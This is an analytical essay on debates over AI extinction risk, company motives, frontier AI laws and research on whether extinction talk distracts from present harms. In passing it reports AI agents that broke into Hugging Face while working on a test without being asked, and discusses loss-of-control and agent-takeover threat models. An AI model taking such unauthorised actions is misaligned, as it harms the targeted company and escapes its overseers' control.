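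Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots took much the same view of the proposal as the one in the table. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors that would give paying customers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies control its safety through private deals. So the plaintiffs' side accepts that the danger may be real but doesn't trust the companies to manage it. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

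The example leaves out other competitors. A joint slowdown would lose American companies money if customers could switch to a Chinese model that kept improving. Amodei's plan deals with this by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The restrictions would also protect his company from competition. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the scheme to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

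The timing also has two explanations. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023. He says models at the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks, and the situation is now "totally different". The Hugging Face break-in supports him. But his company's position had changed too. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, and a company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one that is catching up.

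A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives when safety and profit conflict. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's cyberattack capabilities, which presumably reduced its sales. It also committed to the outside evaluators, who may find things that embarrass it, without waiting for its rivals. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI work.

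Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its warnings. In October *Politico* published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that thinks progress is dangerously fast has an obvious reason to want the government to have stronger powers. Perhaps Anthropic was asking for what it thought could become law, given that President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

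The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. This clause is the part of the dispute that matters most to people suffering present-day harms, because many American rules on hiring software and insurance algorithms are state laws. A federal law about catastrophe that cancelled them would benefit the companies and hurt the people those laws protect, even if its supporters sincerely feared extinction.

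### Wealthy opponents

Many rich people are paying to defeat the rules that talk of extinction inspires, whereas one would expect most of them to encourage such talk if it simply served their interests. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as founders of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who favour regulation. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, shares their outlook. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI developers their chips, has become a leading opponent of a slowdown.

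Their interests are at least as obvious as Amodei's. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers trained fewer models, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups that strict rules could hurt. Brockman's case is stranger. He helped found a fund that fights regulation while OpenAI's chief executive was welcoming a federal safety framework, so the company can benefit whichever of them gets their way.

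Andreessen has used the argument from interests himself. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported American states' bans on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from the bans by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen compared some AI executives to the bootleggers, saying they want the government to protect them from start-ups and free software. He may be right about some of them, but his own firm would profit if people believed him. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because of Amodei's investments therefore has to dismiss Andreessen's reassurance too.

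Experts are divided in the same way. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (a Google vice president and three Montreal academics) argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue AI is too unlikely to be a global priority. One of their reasons is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so people would have many chances to intervene before machines could do without them. The three academics belong to Mila, the institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who has signed several of the best-known warnings. Richards and colleagues also point out that anyone who took the danger entirely seriously might want governments to control AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons, which no AI company would profit from.

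People with little reason to help AI companies have taken up the extinction warnings. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand heavy restrictions. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Opponents can therefore use the extinction framing against AI companies, even if the companies' executives helped to popularise it.

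The framing serves some wealthy people and threatens others. It most helps a company that has a technical lead and a reputation for caution, provided the resulting rules are mild. This split among the wealthy doesn't completely answer the critics, because both sides are arguing about how fast to build powerful AI and who should control it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends an essay by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks the quarrel between "doomers" and "accelerationists" overshadows more important questions, such as whom AI systems include and exclude. A worker who filters violent images for a chatbot gains nothing if Andreessen wins the argument, and may not gain much if Amodei does.

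### The TESCREAL genealogy

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place doomers and accelerationists in a single tradition. In a 2024 paper they call it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that posthuman minds will spread through space. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better. Torres is a former longtermist who co-wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

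*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their history. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. This first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. A second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering offered the prospect of changing people within one generation. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL movements as examples of the second wave. They argue that the movements all have roots in transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists developed, and share many members, an expectation of either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ.

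The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity could no longer sustain an advanced society. He thought the process was too slow to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email to a mailing list for extropians, in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated it.

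This history doesn't help establish whether an AI system could escape control. *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument a genetic fallacy, which means judging an idea by its origins, and jokes that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which statisticians now use to detect racial discrimination in hiring.

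The field's history can still help identify assumptions it inherited. The fear that humanity might destroy itself owes little to transhumanism, since atomic scientists were voicing it in the 1940s. The idea of humanity's lost potential owes much more, because Bostrom first defined it in terms of the failure to become posthuman. This history is a reason to examine what the field counts as a good future, and particularly which people it considers improved, but not a reason to change an estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

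Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders see what Silicon Valley's factions have in common. Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths and Yudkowsky thinks building it now will kill everyone, but both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres do acknowledge that not everyone who works on advanced AI holds these views.

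Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because a person who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Torres, for example, is one of longtermism's fiercest critics but shares Yudkowsky's worry that AI could cause extinction. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that advanced technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it.

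The paper's best argument, which doesn't depend on eugenics, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers need to know what a product is for before they can test it. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are unsafe by nature, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. Amodei cites the incident as a reason to slow down, but it is at least as good a reason to follow Gebru and Torres's recommendation and build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

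### Do the people who warn believe it?

In a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* called for action on "actual risks" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. The word "fearmongering" suggests that the people giving the warnings want to frighten others. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, reply that it is absurd to assume that people can't worry about both kinds of risk. They add that any safety warning threatens somebody's interests, so people who give one should expect attacks on their character and motives. They advise decision-makers to ignore such attacks unless the attacks affect the credibility of the advice.

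Price and Connelly have interests of their own, since both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their advice is still sound, and the evidence for sincerity is strong. More than 100 professors of AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction (Brauner and Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to speak freely. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and says the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

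People who are independent of the companies can still have incentives to warn of catastrophe. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Researchers on catastrophic risk now expect their field to receive more than a billion dollars a year from one funder, and that money would shrink if the danger turned out to be small. The donors' interests also overlap with the companies'. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part.

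The doubts are more reasonable about some individuals than about the group. Musk registered a new AI company less than three weeks before signing the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause. He had been warning about AI since at least 2014, so he probably did fear it, but not enough to keep him from developing it. Many executives say that they build dangerous technology because somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. People can sincerely believe this, but it is easier to believe if they already want to build the technology.

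Sincerity also proves less than either side tends to assume. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a warning can be sincere and mistaken. AI company executives know things about their systems that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen when they describe a danger. But they have no similar advantage in deciding how society should respond, and that is the question their interests affect most directly. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Outside researchers with enough access can test how close current models are to doing that, and their results won't depend on what he stands to gain. Legislators have no such test for his company's bill, and should ask who would benefit if it passed.

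## How do risk categories decide what laws and safety bodies deal with?

A law on catastrophic AI risk has to define "catastrophic", and the officials who enforce it have no duty to deal with anything outside the definition. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to list five decisions that risk-based regulators always have to make: who or what is at risk, how much risk is acceptable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and what powers and money go with each category. In European meat inspection, for example, the risk is to public health and inspectors measure it by testing for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, so an abattoir could pass every test even if its workers were often injured.

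Fry argues that risk-based rules tend to reproduce existing ideas about whose interests matter most. One way to check this is to see how the main documents on AI risk would classify a single harm. Suppose software that decides who qualifies for medical treatment has a design mistake and wrongly refuses a million people over four years. One in 10,000 of them dies as a result. That makes 100 deaths, about one every two weeks, scattered across many hospitals. The elderly man in Kamala Harris's 2023 speech, who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, could be one of the million.

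Nobody would notice these deaths in the mortality figures. At the ordinary American rate of about nine deaths per 1,000 people a year, about 36,000 of the million would have died in those four years anyway, so the software would raise the total by less than 0.3%. Somebody would have to examine the software's decisions to find the mistake.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries attending and the EU agreed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy but focused mainly on the most capable models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit, Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute and commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

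The first full edition of the report, which is not binding, came out in January 2025 and used wider categories than any of the laws that followed. It divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions included bias and unreliable products as well as loss of control, so the screening system would fit there easily. Systemic risks included job losses, invasion of privacy, damage to the environment and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on risks emerging from the most advanced models and no longer had a separate section on bias.

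The international AI summits shifted from a focus on safety to a broader set of subjects. The Seoul summit of May 2024 still focused mainly on safety but added innovation and inclusion. The Paris summit of February 2025 was billed as an "action" summit and produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. In February 2026, India organised its AI Impact Summit around "people, planet and progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as jobs, social inclusion and poorer countries' access to computing power.

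This wider agenda has so far had less effect on regulation than one narrow agreement from Seoul, in which 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Legislators later turned that practice into law. The narrow agreement may have had more effect partly because a threshold for help with bioweapons gives a company something specific to test, while a commitment to inclusion leaves open what anyone has to do.

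### "Not focus on issues such as bias"

When the government launched Britain's institute, it said the institute would look at everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Explaining the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

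Securitisation theorists would recognise the change of name, but the letter covers present dangers as well as future ones. Fraud and child abuse are happening now, and Kyle set up a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He also kept the possibility that AI models themselves become dangerous. The retained subjects all involve either a person who means harm or a machine that people can't control. The screening system involves neither, so it falls outside the institute's focus regardless of how many patients it harms.

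Kyle wrote that his department was still dealing with bias through work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system does what it should) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition. The competition awarded less than £500,000 in its first round, while the institute grew out of a taskforce that had £100 million. Including the department's assurance work would narrow that gap somewhat.

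### What makes a company act

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company has to add protections or delay the release. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks differ in name and structure but mostly cover the same three dangers: cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most have no threshold for a model that works worse for one racial group, or that systematically disadvantages Black people seeking housing or jobs.

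Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. The Canadian company Cohere includes "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", such as discriminatory outcomes. Cohere's wording fits the screening system best, because the software harms patients in normal use. NVIDIA's would apply only if the wrong refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination against some groups. Each framework covers only its own company's models, so neither would help if the hospitals had bought from another company.

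Companies have a reasonable argument for their short list. Once a model has helped someone make a virus, updating the model can't undo that, whereas a hospital can correct a biased program after complaints. This is a good reason to put the strictest controls on weapons, but a weaker one for having no threshold for discrimination, because a correction in the fourth year would come too late for most of the 100 patients who die.

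Silva and Oduro add that companies write these frameworks internally, without democratic debate, and that the frameworks influence which tests researchers build. A safety team with a limited budget will first build the tests its framework requires.

### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California made the frameworks compulsory in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. Its findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, observe that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The law now requires every large developer of frontier models to publish one, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover "catastrophic risks", and for the screening system to count as one it would have to pass four tests:

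1. **The model.** The law covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most hospital software is far simpler, but suppose that this system runs on a frontier model.
2. **The size of the harm.** The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. With 100 deaths, the case passes.
3. **A "single incident".** The harm must arise from one incident. A lawyer might argue that the design mistake was the incident and the refusals its consequences, but a million separate decisions over four years would be hard to fit under that phrase.
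4. **The conduct.** The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in one of a few listed ways. Those are a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The screening system fails, because a mistaken refusal is none of these. Murder requires at least a conscious disregard for life, and the list doesn't include negligence.

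By contrast, an AI agent's cyberattack that shut down a hospital's computers and killed 51 patients in one night would meet every condition, despite causing about half as many deaths.

Even without the single-incident condition, the law would not cover the screening system, which would still fail the test of conduct. Critics might concentrate on that condition because it rules out accumulative risk, meaning catastrophe that builds up from many smaller harms. The harm is large enough to qualify, because California's legislators set the bar for casualties very low. Fifty deaths is about one sixteen-millionth of the roughly 800 million that would make a global catastrophe by the usual standard. But the legislators kept the kinds of event that people fear could end in extinction, such as a new pathogen or a machine that escapes control.

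Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The 50-person threshold doesn't apply to some of these incidents, so a developer that loses control of a model must report it if even one person is hurt. Members of the public can file reports too, but a patient who reported a refusal would have to explain why it qualified as a critical safety incident, and under these definitions it wouldn't.

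From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the annual review can change which companies are covered without considering the range of harms.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, and these did not have to come from a single incident. The screening system's 100 deaths would have met that number, although that version also required a weapon or criminal conduct by the model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed the amended version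 on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new definition matches California's and adds the single-incident requirement.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Having one definition to follow helps companies that operate in both states, but it also means that a harm missing from California's list is missing from New York's.

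### Where Europe's code puts discrimination

The European Union's AI Act has no casualty threshold. It requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

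That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four risks that a company must always assess. Three are the familiar ones, and the fourth is "harmful manipulation", which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Discrimination and privacy appear in a separate list of examples. A company must use that list when it looks for other systemic risks, but it decides for itself whether its model poses any of them.

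Civil society groups objected to this division while the code was in draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the March 2025 draft put bias, discrimination and privacy on an optional list, although the Act's own preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) added that the draft departed from the International AI Safety Report, which included risks to fundamental rights. The final code partly addressed their objections by requiring companies to consider the wider list, but companies can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

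The drafters had a legal argument for their choice. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and far simpler software can also discriminate. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs wrote that they had drafted for only about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier. On that reading, a company could leave out the screening system because an ordinary statistical program might have refused the same patients. This follows the Act's wording fairly closely, but it has the odd result that the more easily old technology can cause a harm, the less attention that harm gets in the rules for new technology.

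The code's reporting rules are much broader. Samwald and colleagues give a company two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for one person's death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The model's involvement can be indirect, so if the screening software runs on a signatory's model, the first death would require a report, even without another 50 deaths or a single incident that caused them all. But the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, and it may never find out if it supplied the model to a software firm that then supplied a hospital.

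The table brings together the results for the screening case.

| Rule or body | What it covers | The screening case |
|---|---|---|
| Most company frameworks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Not covered |
| NVIDIA's framework | Also unlawful discrimination at scale | Covered only if the refusals discriminate |
| Cohere's framework | Also harm in ordinary use | Probably covered, if Cohere made the model |
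| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks with security implications | Outside its focus |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Not covered |
| EU code: risk assessment | Four specified risks, and others the company identifies | Up to the company |
| EU code: incident reports | One death, serious harm to health, or a breach of fundamental rights | Covered once the company knows |
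| EU high-risk rules | Listed uses, including public decisions on healthcare | Partly covered, from December 2027 |

### Do other laws cover the rest?

Defenders of the narrow categories reply that a law on catastrophic risk isn't meant to handle medical refusals, because other laws already do. Kyle's letter makes this argument about bias, and the preamble to the EU code notes that other European laws complement it. The principle is sensible, because someone who can tell whether a model would help build a nerve agent has no special skill in judging insurance claims, and an agency responsible for every harm from AI would probably do much of its work badly. But the patients are protected only if the other laws cover their case and somebody enforces them in time.

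A California law in force since January 2025 is the best evidence for the reply. It requires a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software alone, to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law applies to health insurers without requiring a minimum number of deaths or a loss of control over a machine. It could prevent most of the wrong refusals if doctors really review each case, but it will prevent far fewer if they approve the software's answers in a few seconds each.

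Anti-discrimination law is less suited to the case. A federal rule issued in 2024 requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in software that supports decisions about patients' care. But a system that denies care to people of every race, sex and age at the same rate doesn't discriminate, even if it kills 100 of them. Even when the errors harm some groups more than others, the government might not pursue them. The harm from biased software is usually unintended and takes the form of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

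In a 2019 study cited by Silva and Oduro, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, it ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients chosen for extra help from about 18% to 47%. New York's financial and health regulators then told the company behind the algorithm to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate. Existing regulators had the power to act, but they used it only after outside researchers had obtained the data and found the problem. The financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will also house the office that enforces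 the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to submit their own reports to the regulator.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". The EU's AI Act therefore bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, including software that ranks job applicants. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act also lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and those that assess risk and set prices in health insurance. Software that a public health service uses to screen people for eligibility would clearly be high-risk. A private insurer's program for deciding individual claims might not be, because it neither assesses risk nor sets prices.

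Where the high-risk rules apply, they are well suited to this kind of harm. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) counts one death, or one breach of the laws protecting fundamental rights, as a serious incident. It also covers "widespread infringement", unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several countries. That category lets officials add up many small harms, which California's single-incident condition prevents.

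The high-risk duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that the systemic-risk duties for the largest models stayed on schedule, and that the Commission has been able to fine those models' developers since August 2026. The reason seems to be practical delays rather than a decision by legislators to put catastrophe first. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up their enforcement authorities. The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, and the Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025, also dealt with present-day harms.

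The delay matters to patients whatever its motive. Legal 500 says the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate rule. A private clinic that installed the screening software in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore use it to refuse patients until 2030 without ever having to meet the high-risk rules.

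In the United States, state attorneys general can also sue companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, without waiting for laws about AI. This partly supports the division-of-labour reply, because such a suit doesn't require 50 deaths or a machine out of control. But most of these suits come after the harm, and they depend on evidence that the refused patients wouldn't have. Someone who took bad advice from a chatbot can often produce the conversation, while a refused patient may have only a letter saying that the treatment isn't covered.

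The reply is right that other laws cover much of what the catastrophic-risk laws leave out, at least on paper. The larger difference is when the two kinds of law apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain, before releasing a model, how they look for catastrophic dangers. Outside the EU's postponed rules, patients mostly depend on someone noticing a pattern afterwards, and it won't show up in mortality figures. Yet the screening software would wrongly refuse nearly 5,000 people in its first week, and doctors who reviewed a random sample of those decisions would have a good chance of catching the mistake. In much of the United States, no law requires that review.

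## Have present harms lost attention to talk of extinction?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present-day harms. Critics rely on it when they suspect that a country has no rule on wrongful medical refusals because its legislators were busy with the risk of extinction. The country may instead lack a rule because nobody ever pressed legislators for one.

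Talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms in a single conversation. Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". His listeners learned nothing about surveillance from that answer. But one interview can't show whether voters, governments or scientists now give less attention to surveillance than they otherwise would.

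### Three claims to test

If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, people who hear about it would worry less about discrimination or job losses, or do less about them. Governments would pass fewer or weaker rules on present-day harms, and scientists would study those harms less.

All of these predictions are easy to get wrong because they compare the actual world with one in which people talked much less about extinction. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month on AI, 60 of them about present-day harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it runs 300 a month, 100 of them about present-day harms. The share about those harms has fallen from 60% to 33%, but the number has risen by 40. The warning has distracted the newspaper from present-day harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have run more than 100 articles on them, so neither the falling share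 nor the rising total is enough to show whether it did.

### Reading about extinction

Experiments avoid this problem by showing extinction stories to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

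One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read headlines about AI's immediate risks, a third read headlines about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

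The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
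| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not think it was less capable of causing immediate harms. In Study 1, they thought it was more capable of both. In every group of Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

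The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2. After reading about extinction, participants thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The result was clearly significant on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study. If none of the effects were real, about one of the 27 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, which is so close to the threshold that it should not be taken as evidence of no effect.

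Study 3 is better evidence because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each of them rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas those in Study 2 rated one at random. The effect on impact was slightly positive. Its P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a drop of more than 0.2 on a ten-point scale is unlikely. But the two studies' results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, and half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Perhaps the headlines affected British readers differently, but nobody has checked.

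Participants could also give every harm a nine out of ten, whereas a voter or a campaigner has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

The participants answered straight after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what happens when extinction stories appear every week for years. The questionnaire also reminded participants of immediate harms by asking about them. Readers get no such reminder when a newspaper drops a story about insurance software to make room for one about extinction. An issue can also stay off the agenda without anyone persuading the public that it is harmless, as air pollution did in Gary. An experiment on readers would miss that kind of distraction because it happens among editors and officials.

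### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between warnings about AI. They work for organisations that want stronger rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, and they wanted to know which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to.

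Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, but even there they ranked fourth of six. Existential risk warnings are unlikely to draw many activists away from other causes, because they move so few people to act.

However, inequality and mental health also did poorly, so respondents did not simply prefer present harms to future ones. They responded to harms they could imagine happening to their own families. Office workers can easily picture losing their jobs to AI, but many have never had reason to picture software rejecting them because of their race. Fear of unemployment may therefore draw more attention away from people who suffer discrimination than fear of extinction does.

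Google searches followed a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction", even around the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" rose too, which had not happened after any event about extinction. The researchers concede that searches are a crude measure of concern, and their data end before the louder warnings of 2026.

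They advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then press for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits, tests before release and legal liability. If campaigners took this advice, fear of extinction would bring more attention to present-day harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But a campaigner who raised these harms mainly to prevent extinction might accept a law that audits only the largest models, and the parents who had testified for it might find that it did not cover the chatbot their child used.

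### Who is afraid

Polls in the United States mostly find fear of extinction more often among people who are less well off, which is evidence against the idea that it is a concern of the rich. According to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of registered voters in early March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 59% among households with incomes under $50,000 and 58% among Hispanic voters. These group figures are rough, because the whole sample was 1,004 people.

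Concern about human extinction is about as common outside the technology industry as within it. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents.

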